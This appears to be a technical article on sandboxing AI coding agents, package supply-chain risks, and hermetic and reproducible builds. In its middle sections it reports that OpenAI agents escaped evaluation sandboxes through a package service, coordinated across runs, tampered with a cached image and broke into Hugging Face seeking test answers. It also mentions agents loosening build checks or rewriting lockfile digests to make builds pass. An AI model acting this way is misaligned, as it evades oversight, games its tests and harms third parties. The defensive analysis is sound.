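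It could still use the key by sending its own requests through the same proxy. @IT describes the same limit for keys used to log in to other servers. Code in Docker Sandboxes can ask a program on the host to log in for it, so it can use the key while the sandbox runs but can't copy it.

Hostile code that borrows a credential can do less harm if the credential has narrow permissions. A token for the date library might let the agent read one repository and propose changes for an hour, but not publish a release. The expiry limits how long a thief can use the token, and the permissions limit what hostile code can do through the proxy. Both limits depend on the service that checks the token. In June 2026, a flaw in a package service at OpenAI let agents turn an ordinary credential into an administrator's, according to OpenAI.

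### A key sent to the wrong address

The proxy also has to limit where it sends each key. Docker Sandboxes did not do this correctly until November 30, 2026. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs discovered the flaw, CVE-2026-136998.

Docker Sandboxes can load kits, which are ready-made agent configurations that other people may publish and update. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the web domains that could receive the developer's key. In later runs, it checked whether the developer had approved the AI service but not whether the domain matched the recorded ones, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*. An update to the kit could then change the destination, and the proxy would send the real key there without asking again.

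The virtual machine worked as designed, and the key never entered it. The flaw affected 13 built-in services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, from version 0.43.0 until it was fixed in 0.55.0. PCQuest reports that the researchers demonstrated the flaw with a test key and that nobody has confirmed widespread exploitation. That is only mildly reassuring, because Docker logged that it had allowed the connection but not that it had added a key, so victims may have seen no sign of an attack.

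Version 0.55.0 sends a key only to destinations that the developer approved for it, and treats an approval without a destination as missing. Docker had introduced a similar rule for user-defined secrets four weeks earlier, in version 0.51.0. Upgrading doesn't help with a key that has already leaked. PCQuest advises developers to replace any key that might have leaked, and to check their bills and repositories for activity they don't recognise.

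### Files that programs outside later trust

By default, Claude Code and Docker Sandboxes both let the agent write directly to the project directory on the host. Many files there contain instructions for other programs. Git runs scripts called hooks, some of them just before it saves a change. Code editors load task lists from the project, and some look there for a copy of Python to run. Hostile code in the sandbox can change one of these files so that its commands run on the laptop, with the maintainer's full permissions, the next time the maintainer uses Git or the editor.

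Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* argues that an agent can affect the host even if it can write only inside the project, because on a developer's machine "project files are often executable infrastructure". Pillar reported escapes from four coding agents, and @IT describes the common pattern as tools outside the sandbox trusting files from inside it. At least one case also involved the sandbox's own rules. In Antigravity, Google's coding tool, the Seatbelt profile listed what to forbid instead of what to allow, and it left the agent access to some macOS features that could run code outside the sandbox.

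Reviewing the agent's changes may not catch such a file, because hooks aren't part of the project's recorded history and so don't appear in the diff that reviewers normally read.

One answer is to make the dangerous paths read-only. Claude Code prevents sandboxed commands from changing its settings files, so an agent can't loosen its own restrictions. It also protects the hooks and configuration in a Git directory shared by several working copies. These protections cover only the files someone thought to list, and the host has to enforce them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (August 2026) recorded that Docker Sandboxes applied a read-only setting inside the virtual machine but not on the host's side of the shared folder, so code in the sandbox could still write to the folder.

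The other option is to give the agent a disposable workspace. In Docker's clone mode, the agent works on its own copy of the repository, and the maintainer fetches the finished changes through Git. Git doesn't transfer hooks with the code, so they stay in the sandbox. A build script can still come across, but as a change that a reviewer can see. Deleting the sandbox deletes everything the maintainer didn't fetch.

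Copying files out of a disposable workspace requires another opening in the sandbox. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists a flaw in Docker's file-copying command, rated 8.4 out of 10 for severity, that could let a copy started by the user read or overwrite files outside the shared directory. Docker fixed it in November. The Hacker News reports that Docker had warned in September of a critical flaw on Macs that let code in the virtual machine read and change any file that the user could. Both flaws removed much of the protection that a separate kernel provides, without an attack on that kernel.

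Sandboxes can also affect one another. Supported agents in Docker Sandboxes can all write to a shared store of skills, which are small bundles of instructions and scripts, unless the user turns sharing off. If a hostile package changes a skill in one sandbox, any sandbox that later loads that skill is also exposed.

### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's security testers drew up nine controls for coding agents, based on their experience with indirect prompt injection.

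| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good destinations | Required |
| Block writing outside the workspace | Required |
| Block writing to configuration files, wherever they are | Required |
| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended |
| Put the whole editor in the sandbox, with its hooks, tool servers and everything else it starts | Recommended |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualisation | Recommended |
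| Ask the user every time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended |
| Inject secrets instead of sharing them with the agent | Recommended |
| Manage the sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't build up in it | Recommended |

NVIDIA argues that the operating system has to enforce these rules because an application can't monitor a command once that command starts another program. A flaw in Cursor, a code editor, supports this view. Cursor's agent ran certain shell commands without checking them against the list of approved commands, and those shell commands could change what a harmless-looking command did when the user later approved it. Pillar Security found that attackers could exploit the flaw even when the list was empty. Cursor fixed it in version 2.3.

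NVIDIA doesn't allow the agent to change configuration files, even with the user's approval. A user who wants a change has to make it by hand. That seems right for hooks and tool servers, because they often run outside the sandbox, where one careless approval could undo every other control.

Blocking reads is only a recommendation, perhaps because a secret does less harm if it can't leave the machine. But egress controls have gaps, so a recommendation seems too weak. An agent that can read the maintainer's keys and reach a code host that allows public uploads can leak the keys. The date library's tests don't need those keys, so blocking access to them wouldn't interfere with the tests.

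NVIDIA also considers it inadequate to approve an action once and allow it from then on, which is how Claude Code treats new network hosts by default. The danger is that an old approval can cover a new destination, as happened with the Docker flaw. But people quickly stop reading prompts if they are asked every time. As a compromise, NVIDIA would let the agent work freely in its workspace, except on configuration files, and take a few specific actions outside it. A company-wide list would block access to the most sensitive files, even if the user approved it. The agent would ask the user about everything else, which should leave few enough requests for the user to read.

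The guidance rests on professional experience, and NVIDIA gives no measurements of how many attacks each control stops.

### The package service at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. The agents got software packages through JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted on its own network and which fetched the packages from public registries.

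According to OpenAI's technical report, this service was the boundary that failed. It had internet access, and the agents could reach it. Many runs shared a credential that let them write to it, and agents in separate runs used that permission to leave each other notes. At first, they could do this without exploiting a flaw.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. By May 26, agents in training runs had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. On June 27, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. By July 5, OpenAI had found that agents had administrator control of the service, and it took the service offline. Over two days, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths, removed the shared credential from new runs and limited the requests agents could make. Testing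 resumed on July 7.

The next day, agents found another flaw and reached the public internet again. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but untrusted code could still contact a complicated service with its own internet connection. On July 9, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. The network controls blocked the connection, and the agent went through the package service instead.

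The agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13 to look for the answers to their test. They used flaws in those systems and credentials that other people had accidentally published. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, according to METR's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13. The account of the missed warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. That account is credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI,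 but outsiders haven't checked whether it is complete.

After the break-in, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment. It required virtual machines for these runs and at first blocked all their outbound connections. High-risk runs are no longer allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except for a service that supplies cached pages to specific jobs. Two separate layers now enforce the network rules, one at the sandbox and one around the whole group of machines, so that a single flaw shouldn't open both. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though that is easier to claim in hindsight, when the company knows what to look for.

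A maintainer who uses Codex probably faces a lower risk. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often when they ran with Codex's usual harness and instructions. But this network layout is common. Many companies have an internal package service that their build machines can reach and that can itself reach the internet.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A misconfigured boundary can fail without any new flaw in the software. Trying a few forbidden connections before each run would catch some of these errors with little effort, and OpenAI is now adding automatic checks that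 its own controls work.

### What a closed network costs

OpenAI's incident began with tasks that the closed network had made impossible. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying and eventually attacked the package service, one of the few things it could reach. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

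Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, so impossible tasks weren't the only cause. But anyone who closes the network should still check that the tasks are possible without it, and give agents an acceptable way to stop and report that something is missing.

In everyday work, sandbox network controls mostly cause trouble by breaking tools. Docker's November release notes list fixes for several such problems. For example, some company firewalls rejected the sandbox's encrypted connections, and certain downloads from GitHub failed once the user had stored a GitHub key. Developers are tempted to respond to each failure by allowing another host or running the command outside the sandbox.

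Mirrors, internal copies of public packages, avoid many of these failures, but someone has to add new packages and security updates and control who can write to the mirror. A mirror that fetches missing packages on demand needs an internet connection, which makes it a possible way out of the sandbox, as at OpenAI. A mirror that serves only stored files is safer, but an agent that needs anything else has to wait for a person to add it. This would happen often with a small mirror, since agents often find out partway through a task which packages they need.

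A mirror can also supply the wrong file. During the July incident, agents replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with their own, under the original name. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it.

For the date library, the maintainer could split the work into two steps. The agent first downloads the time-zone package and its dependencies, with access only to the registry. The sandbox then loses its network connection before the tests run. This causes little trouble as long as the list of dependencies is complete before the tests begin.

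## Hermetic builds: fixing every input before compilation

Downloading everything first and then cutting off the network also works for the build itself. Besides keeping the machine safe, the maintainer wants the released library to contain the time-zone tables that the agent tested, compiled by a known compiler, and nothing unexpected.

A build works like a mathematical function:

artifact = f(source, dependencies, toolchain, environment, instructions)

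For the date library, the source is a specific revision of its code, and the dependencies include everything the time-zone package itself needs. The environment includes system settings and processor type, and the instructions are the commands and their options. Only these inputs can affect the result of a hermetic build.

Ordinary builds often break this rule. They use whatever compiler is on the machine, or download the newest version of a package. They can also miss a changed input. Make, one of the oldest build tools, determines what to recompile by comparing when files last changed. Zwinger (2026), in *Nix*, a bachelor's thesis that reviews the research on one hermetic build tool, points out that Make tracks only the dependencies someone has declared. If the maintainer upgrades the compiler, Make may keep using files that the old compiler produced.

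A hermetic build can still produce different files on two runs, for example if the compiler writes the current time into its output (see the next section).

### From a name to a digest

The date library's configuration file might require version 2.1 or later of the time-zone package. The package manager picks a version that fits, does the same for that package's own dependencies, and writes its choices to a lockfile. In many languages, the lockfile also records a digest for every file. Developers call this pinning. The next installation fetches the same versions and rejects any file whose digest differs from the recorded one.

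A lockfile usually covers only one package manager. In *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024) consider lockfiles insufficient for projects whose dependencies come from several ecosystems. If the date library is in Rust but links to a C library from the operating system, the Rust lockfile covers neither the C library nor the C compiler. A container image can hold all of these, but rebuilding it from its recipe may give different contents, so the project has to pin the image too.

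The build platform's configuration also needs pinning, and AI agents tend not to pin it. GitHub Actions, GitHub's build platform, lets projects reuse build steps published by others. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two coding agents on ten tasks that called for such steps, running each task three times. In all 30 runs, both agents referred to the step by a label such as "v4", which its owner can move to different code at any time, rather than by a commit identifier, which always refers to the same code.

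### A Nix derivation

Nix is a package manager and build tool that began as Eelco Dolstra's research project in the early 2000s. To package the date library for Nix, the maintainer writes a short function that lists the source archive with its SHA-256 digest, the time-zone package, the build tools and any options. Nix evaluates the function to produce a derivation, a build recipe that specifies the program to run, its arguments, its environment variables and the exact derivation of every dependency.

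Next, Nix fetches the source over the network. According to the *Advanced Attributes* page of the Nix manual, only a fixed-output derivation may use the network. The author of such a step declares the digest of its result in advance. Nix computes the digest of what it fetched and stops the build if it doesn't match the declared one.

Compilation then runs in a sandbox built from the same Linux namespaces as the sandboxes around coding agents. The compiler has no network access and can access only the source, the declared dependencies and a temporary directory. Nix doesn't pass on the user's environment variables. According to Zwinger, it initially sets PATH to "/path-not-set" and HOME to "/homeless-shelter", so a script that relies on either fails quickly.

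When the build finishes, Nix gives all the files the same timestamp and standard permissions. It stores them in a directory whose name includes a hash of all the inputs. If the maintainer changes one compiler option, the new build goes into a different directory, and the old build stays available in case the new one doesn't work.

Malka and colleagues tested whether Nix could recreate old build environments. They took 200 versions of Nixpkgs, the main collection of Nix packages, from 2017 to 2023, and re-evaluated about 7 million packages on different hardware with a different version of Nix. For 99.99% of them, the storage path matched the historical one, which means the build environment was identical. The exceptions all used features that deliberately let in outside information.

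They then rebuilt the oldest version and succeeded with 14,452 of the 14,461 packages that had built in 2017. Three of the nine failures occurred because the sandbox leaked the operating system or kernel version to a build script, which rejected it. Success meant only that the build finished, and the researchers downloaded ready-made dependencies from Nix's servers. Rebuilding the whole collection from source would be much harder, because each package that fails affects every package that depends on it, and some of the original source files may no longer be online.

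### A Bazel action

Bazel, Google's build tool, divides a build into steps called actions. One action might compile the file that reads dates, another might compile the file that handles time zones, and a third might link the compiled results. According to Bazel's documentation, each action has declared inputs, output names, a command line and environment variables. Bazel creates a directory that holds only the declared inputs, runs the command there and keeps only the declared outputs.

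If a command looks for an undeclared file in Bazel's sandbox directory, it fails. *Sandboxing*, by the consultancy VirtusLab, describes an action that works without the sandbox but fails inside it because its author forgot to declare one text file. But a tool can still read files elsewhere on the disk by their full paths, so the sandbox is better at catching forgotten inputs than at stopping hostile code.

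Bazel also allows network access by default, according to *Flag if networking is allowed or denied by default*, the note that accompanied the code for changing this. VirtusLab's *Hermeticity Settings* lists three settings that close the most common gaps: one blocks the network, one keeps the user's environment variables out of the build, and one replaces the machine's own compilers with pinned ones.

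Bazel's stronger Linux sandbox needs to create namespaces, which Docker containers normally forbid. If a coding agent runs Bazel inside a container, Bazel switches to a weaker sandbox without an error, or to none if the machine supports none. The weaker sandbox still hides files that the build didn't declare as inputs, but it can't block the network or protect files elsewhere in the container. Giving the container full privileges would restore the stronger sandbox but weaken the barrier around the agent. It seems better to name the required sandbox in Bazel's settings, so that the build stops if that sandbox isn't available, and to run release builds on a machine that supports it.

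### An undeclared download and a changed package

Suppose the agent writes a build script that downloads the latest time-zone table from a website, rather than adding the time-zone package. The script works on the maintainer's laptop, and the tests pass.

Suppose a library's build script downloads a time zone table from a website. In Nix, the download fails and so does the build. The same happens in Bazel with the network blocked. With Bazel's default settings, the build succeeds, and the library contains a table that isn't in the list of inputs. If a government changes its summer time next month, the same source code will produce a different library. Anyone who takes over the website can also decide what goes into the next release.

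The right fix is to declare the table as an input, with its address and digest. But an agent trying only to make the build pass could more easily add a single tag to the Bazel rule, which restores that rule's network access even if the project has blocked it for everything else. A reviewer should treat that tag as a request for an exception.

Suppose the agent used the package after all, and the lockfile contains the digest of version 2.1. A month later, the registry or a mirror delivers a different file under the same version number. The package manager detects the mismatch and stops the build before any of the new code runs. The digest can't show whether the cause was a damaged download, a publisher who quietly replaced the file, or an attack.

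An agent can also clear this error by writing the new digest into the lockfile, but that accepts whatever arrived. When a digest changes and the version number doesn't, a person needs to explain why, and the build platform should never update the lockfile by itself.

### Why a cache key must cover every input

Compiling is slow, so build tools keep finished results in a cache and look them up by a key. The key has to cover everything that can affect the result:

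key = H(source, dependencies, toolchain, environment, instructions)

H is a hash function. If two developers' builds have the same key, they have the same inputs, so one developer can use the other's result. Suppose the key leaves out the dependencies, and the maintainer updates the time-zone package to correct an error for Paris without changing the library's own code. The key stays the same, so the cache returns the old library, which still has the error.

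Bazel computes a key for each action. According to Bazel's *Remote Caching*, the action cache maps each key to a description of the result, and a separate store holds the output files, filed by the digest of their contents. Bazel can't hash an input that hasn't been declared, so a key can match a wrong result. VirtusLab's *Hermeticity* describes this as worse than a cache miss, which only slows the build. A wrong result in a shared cache can reach every developer on the project.

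The key also doesn't prove that anyone ran the build. A hostile package on the maintainer's laptop could store a tampered library under the correct key if the laptop can write to the shared cache. A settings file in one of Google's repositories therefore stops developers' machines from uploading their results, so only the build platform uploads them. Another solution is to run the actions on remote machines. The developer's computer then can't interfere with how an action runs or how its result reaches the cache (jmmv.dev, 2025), but everyone has to trust those machines. To prevent the same kind of tampering, a coding agent's sandbox should be able to read a shared cache but not write to it.

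### Package names that don't exist

Language models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent, register one, and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large measurement of invented package names, using 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open-source models recommended didn't exist. The invented packages had 205,474 different names. Around the same time, the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept suggesting "huggingface-cli" and published a harmless package under that name. According to Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, it was downloaded 30,000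 times in three months. Download counts can include automated copying, so the number of people who installed it by mistake may be much lower.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, had 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among the leading ones. The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registers one of those names could reach users of several companies' models at once.

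Churilov, who works alone, has had to correct these figures. Earlier versions counted some correct code as errors, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that uses it. Checking every name against the live registries lowered the rates by about a fifth. The test also used plain questions and answers, without the tools agents can use to look up packages, so the rates may be too high for coding agents.

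Small models that people run on their own computers invent packages much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39.2% of the packages it named. A larger version with 6.7 billion parameters invented 12.6% in Python but 44.8% in Rust.

Attackers don't seem to be registering many of the package names that models invent yet. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 had an owner about six months later. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public during those months. This didn't appear to attract registrations, but the comparison could only have detected a large effect. Researchers may have registered some of the 25 to keep attackers from using them, but at least one had contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names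 under which registries had previously found and removed malware.

### What pinning stops

A package name invented by an AI tool is harmless while nobody has registered it, because the package manager finds nothing to install. If an attacker has registered the name, the package manager downloads the attacker's file and records its digest like any other. From then on, the hermetic build includes exactly that file in every release.

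| What happens | Effect of a pinned digest |
|---|---|
| The registry or a mirror replaces the file for a pinned version | The build stops |
| An attacker publishes a new, harmful version of a pinned package | The build keeps using the old version until someone updates it |
| The agent invents a name that nobody has registered | There is no file to pin, so installation fails |
| The agent invents a name that an attacker has registered | The lockfile pins the harmful file |
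| The agent chooses a real package with a known security flaw | The lockfile pins the flaw until someone updates it |

The last case is common. *YUL*, a tool by Sharma and colleagues, checks each dependency against the public registry before the agent can write it to the configuration file. Without the tool, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%, often because the models relied on memory. Outdated versions aren't always unsafe, and some of these choices were deliberate, for instance to stay compatible with an old version of Java.

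*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 proposed changes to dependencies. The changes written by agents removed 826 known vulnerabilities and added 924. Agents also chose versions with known vulnerabilities more often than people did, even though a fixed version was often available.

With the tool on, the agents used the latest release in 39 of 42 outdated cases for Opus and 52 of 54 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek sometimes mistook the correction for a prompt injection because the suggested version was newer than anything in its training data. The tool also blocks package names that don't exist, but it allows names an attacker has registered, since those do exist. When the researchers told Claude Code to add a made-up package without looking it up, the agent obeyed and the tool stopped it.

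Sharma and colleagues describe a stricter check by Bagmar and Saraf, which also rejects misspelled, untrusted and known-vulnerable packages. It caught 10 of 11 attacks, but Bagmar and Saraf designed both the check and the attacks. Commercial tools such as Socket Firewall compare packages with a database of known malware, which doesn't help against malware nobody has reported yet.

### Install scripts, waiting periods and private mirrors

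Some packages include an install script, for example to compile a component. Attackers like these scripts because they run even if the project never uses the package. Pinning a package doesn't help if its script was harmful from the start.

A project can turn off install scripts except for the few packages that need them. This removes the easiest route of attack, but a hostile package is still unsafe because its ordinary code runs when the tests call it. In a hermetic build, any install script that does run has no access to the network or the maintainer's passwords, though it could still tamper with the library.

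Python's older setup.py files are programs that work out the list of dependencies as they run, so no tool can reliably check the list without running the code. Sharma and colleagues recommend formats that simply list the dependencies.

A project can guard against malicious new releases with a waiting period, ignoring any version less than, say, a week old. This gives security companies and the registry time to find malware, but it also delays security fixes. Sharma and colleagues object to waiting periods for this reason, citing a 2015 study by Cox and colleagues in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. The link may not be causal, since neglected projects probably have other problems too.

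Always requiring the latest release is also risky. If an attacker takes over the time-zone package and publishes a new version, a tool like *YUL* would reject the safe older version and direct the agent to the harmful one within minutes. It seems better to delay routine updates briefly, with an exception for releases that fix a known flaw. This delay would be small compared with existing ones. According to a Datadog report that Sharma and colleagues cite, the median dependency in production is 278 days behind its latest major version.

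A private mirror can enforce the waiting period and a list of approved packages. If the mirror contains only packages that someone has reviewed, installing an invented package name fails even if an attacker has registered it. The mirror also keeps old files available after the public registry deletes them. A lockfile that records each file's digest reduces the need to trust the mirror. When OpenAI's agents replaced a container image in the company's package cache under its original name, the digest would still have changed.

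Companies often keep their internal packages on the same mirror, which creates another vulnerability. In 2021, the researcher Alex Birsan showed that if someone publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's internal one, the package manager may silently install the public version. The package manager should therefore look up internal names only on the mirror.

### What hermetic builds cost

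According to Bazel's documentation, sandboxing rarely slows a build on Linux by more than a few percent. Most of the work is in moving an existing project to Bazel. Engineers at the design company Canva, quoted by sysdesign-wiki, found Bazel hard to adopt because "you must declare every input that a rule depends on". Their list of build steps and files grew to 900,000 entries, and just loading it took minutes.

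The project also has to package its tools. Bazel's *Hermeticity* recommends treating compilers like source code by downloading fixed copies and managing them inside the project. For the date library, that could mean separate compilers for Linux, macOS and Windows, all of which someone has to update. An AI agent could do much of this work, since the sandbox produces an error for most missing inputs. A person would still need to check that the agent had declared the inputs rather than switched off the sandbox.

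Updates can also become slower, which is one of the main criticisms of Nix that Zwinger collects. When a basic library that thousands of packages use gets a security fix, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every package that depends on it, so Nix rebuilds them all. For most of them, the only difference is the path to the fixed library. Guix, a related system, avoids these rebuilds through grafting, which replaces the old path inside the finished files. This works only if the old and new paths have the same length. Nix offers something similar for single packages and, on its own Linux distribution, for the whole system.

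Critics also complain that Nix rebuilds a whole package when a single file changes. Bazel recompiles only the affected parts, which can be up to a hundred times faster. The Garnix project has tried to give Nix the same ability by reusing files from the last successful build, but developers must make sure those files are up to date, as they must with Make. Hermetic builds were supposed to solve that problem. nix-ninja gives every compiled file its own derivation, which is safer but depends on an experimental feature of Nix.

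Nix isn't completely hermetic either. Its sandbox is on by default only on Linux, and even there a build can read the system clock and the kernel version.

The most serious criticism is that Nix can give users packages from servers they don't trust. Nix names a package after its inputs, so a tampered copy has the same path as an untampered one. Zwinger describes two users, Alice and Bob, who share a computer. Alice downloads a tampered package from a server she trusts. Bob doesn't trust that server, but when he needs the package, Nix finds it already installed and gives him Alice's copy.

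Dolstra proposed naming packages after their contents, which would give the two copies different paths. But many programs contain their own path, which isn't known until the program is finished. Nix would have to insert it afterwards, which can break the program. Naming packages by their contents is still experimental in Nix, and the developers of Lix, an offshoot of Nix, plan to drop it. Snix, a rewrite of Nix, instead lets each user keep a separate store while sharing the disk space for identical data.

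None of this protects Bob if the server he trusts is compromised. To address this, the Nix community developed Trustix, which compares the results of several independent servers. It can detect a tampered package only if the honest servers all produce the same file.

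## Reproducible builds: checking a program by building it again

Honest servers often produce different files from the same inputs. Even in a hermetic build, the compiler can read the clock, and jobs that run side by side can finish in a different order each time. The formula for a build therefore needs another term:

artifact = f(declared inputs, circumstances of the run)

A build is reproducible if the artifact does not depend on the circumstances of the build, such as the time, the build directory, the order in which the disk lists files, the timing of parallel jobs or any random numbers.

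Nix fixes the inputs of every package, so it is a good test of how much fixed inputs matter. *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) compares rebuilt packages from 29 versions of the Nixpkgs collection with the files that Nix's servers originally produced. Only 35% of packages from the early years were identical, compared with 93% of those from 2024. Nix used the same approach to inputs throughout, so something else must explain much of the improvement.

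### Where the differences come from

If the packaging tool writes the current time into the package, no two builds match. The usual remedy is SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, an environment variable that holds a time in seconds since the start of 1970. The build platform sets it to the time of the last source change, and tools that support the variable use it instead of the clock. If the date library's source last changed on 14 July 2026 at 09:00 in Paris, the value is 1784012400, and someone who rebuilds the release in 2030 gets the same date in the package.

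A tool that reads the time from SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH may still convert it to local time, and write 09:00 in Paris but 17:00 in Sydney. In July 2026, the Reproducible Builds (2026) project, which catalogues such problems, added a category for output from the font editor FontForge that varies with the time zone. Setting the build's time zone to UTC avoids this. If a tool ignores SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, the project's strip-nondeterminism program can clean up many kinds of finished file.

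Compilers often record the full path of each source file so a debugger can find the code. The maintainer's copy might be in /home/maria/dates and the build platform's in /builds/4417. Path mapping, a compiler option, replaces the start of each path with fixed text such as /src. Nixpkgs automatically checks that the build directory's path doesn't appear in the finished package, as Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann explain in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025).

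A file system may list the files in a directory in any order, so an archive that stores them in that order can differ between computers. The archive tool should sort the files by name, using fixed language settings because alphabetical order varies between languages. It should also record fixed owners, permissions and modification times.

Parallel compilation causes a similar problem. The code that reads dates might finish compiling before the time-zone code on one machine and after it on another. If the build adds each piece to the library as soon as it is ready, the two machines produce libraries with their contents in different orders. The build can avoid this and still compile in parallel if it waits for all the pieces and then joins them in a fixed order. The number of processor cores can also end up in the result, because Nix puts it in an environment variable and some packages save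 environment variables in their files.

Hash tables, a common data structure, can make builds differ because some languages deliberately randomize the order of their entries. A compiler that works through such a table may write the same functions in a different order on each run. Sorting the entries or fixing the random seed solves this. Some toolchains, including Go's, can also stamp the program with an ID that differs between builds. An ID computed from the program's contents would identify it just as well and would stay the same when those contents are the same.

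*SoK* (2025), a review of the research, puts timestamps, build paths and general randomness among the causes of differences between builds with the greatest effect, and also lists digital signatures. A rebuilder doesn't have the publisher's private key and can't recreate a signature stored inside the artifact, so the comparison has to leave that signature out.

### Tracing a mismatch

Comparing digests shows that two files differ but not where. The Reproducible Builds project's diffoscope unpacks both files and any archives inside them, then compares the contents with a tool suited to each format. For the date library, it might trace a mismatch to one line in the manual.

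The output can be much longer. For *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025), researchers ran diffoscope on 12,283 pairs of Java artifacts. The median report was 102 kilobytes and the largest was 3.40 gigabytes, so they searched the reports for known patterns instead of reading them all.

In their 2025 study, Malka and colleagues also looked for the causes of mismatches in 86,317 Nix packages that hadn't matched when rebuilt. They found dates in 14.8% of them, environment variables in 2.2%, build IDs in 2.2% and system details such as the kernel version in 1.3%. Together, these four causes explained only 19.7% of the packages. The true figure for dates is probably higher, because they searched for the year 2024 as text, which would miss a time stored as a number of seconds.

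A single tool can cause thousands of mismatches. In June 2020, the share of Nixpkgs' Python packages that were reproducible fell by almost 90 percentage points, to 6.01%, because an update to pip, Python's package installer, changed how it compiled files. The share recovered after one fix.

Developers can also provoke these problems on purpose with disorderfs, a file system that makes its behaviour unpredictable, for example by shuffling the order in which it lists files. A build that depends on that order then fails the comparison during testing.

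### What independent rebuilders add

Attackers who control the platform that builds the date library can leave the source code alone and insert hostile code during compilation. Reviewers then see nothing wrong in the source, and the release gets a valid signature. A rebuilder is an independent party that builds the same source again and publishes a signed digest of the result. If this digest differs from the release's digest, someone can investigate. If users install only files that all the builders agree on, the attackers have to control every builder.

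The following numbers are invented. Let an attacker control each of k builders, including the original platform, with probability p = 0.05. If the compromises are independent, the attacker controls all of them with probability p^k. Now suppose that all the builders share a component, such as a container image, and the attacker controls it with probability q = 0.01. The attack succeeds either through the shared component or, failing that, by taking over every builder separately:

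P(attack succeeds) = q + (1 − q)p^k

| Builders that must agree (k) | Nothing shared | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

With three builders, the shared component raises the risk 81-fold and accounts for almost 99% of the remaining risk. Adding more builders then barely reduces the risk, while halving q halves it. Three rebuilders with different operators, hosting companies and system images therefore give better protection than ten copies of the same set-up. A compromised compiler is the hardest shared component to avoid (see the next section).

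Requiring every builder to agree can also block installations, because any builder can be offline or behind schedule. If each has no result ready 10% of the time, which is again an invented figure, requiring all three to agree would block 27% of installations. Requiring only two to agree would block 2.8%, but an attacker would then need to control only two builders. If the builders share nothing, the probability of that is 0.725%, which is 58 times the risk under the stricter rule.

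All of this assumes that honest builders get the same file. If 93% of packages are reproducible, as in Nixpkgs, a collection of 100,000 packages would produce about 7,000 mismatches without any attack. Nobody would investigate them all, so a tampered package could easily go unnoticed.

### Reproducibility in Nixpkgs and Debian

Malka and colleagues' 2025 study rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 versions of Nixpkgs, dated 2017 to 2023. More than 99% built successfully. Apart from the dip in 2020, between 69% and 91% of the packages in each version were bit-for-bit identical to the originals, and the figure for the latest version, from April 2023, was more than 90.5%. The extended study later raised the total to 1,321,000 builds and produced the 93% figure for 2024. The originals were up to seven years old, so a match shows that the build still gives the same result on newer machines. This is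 a stronger test than building a package twice on the same day.

Reproducibility rates differ widely between groups of packages. The reproducible share of Python packages rose from 27.64% in December 2017 to 98.28% in April 2023, while the share for Haskell, another programming language, stayed near 60%. The share for packages on Nix's minimal installation disc, which volunteers monitor for mismatches, has stayed above 95% since May 2019. Malka and colleagues suggest that monitoring helps, though these packages may also get more attention in general.

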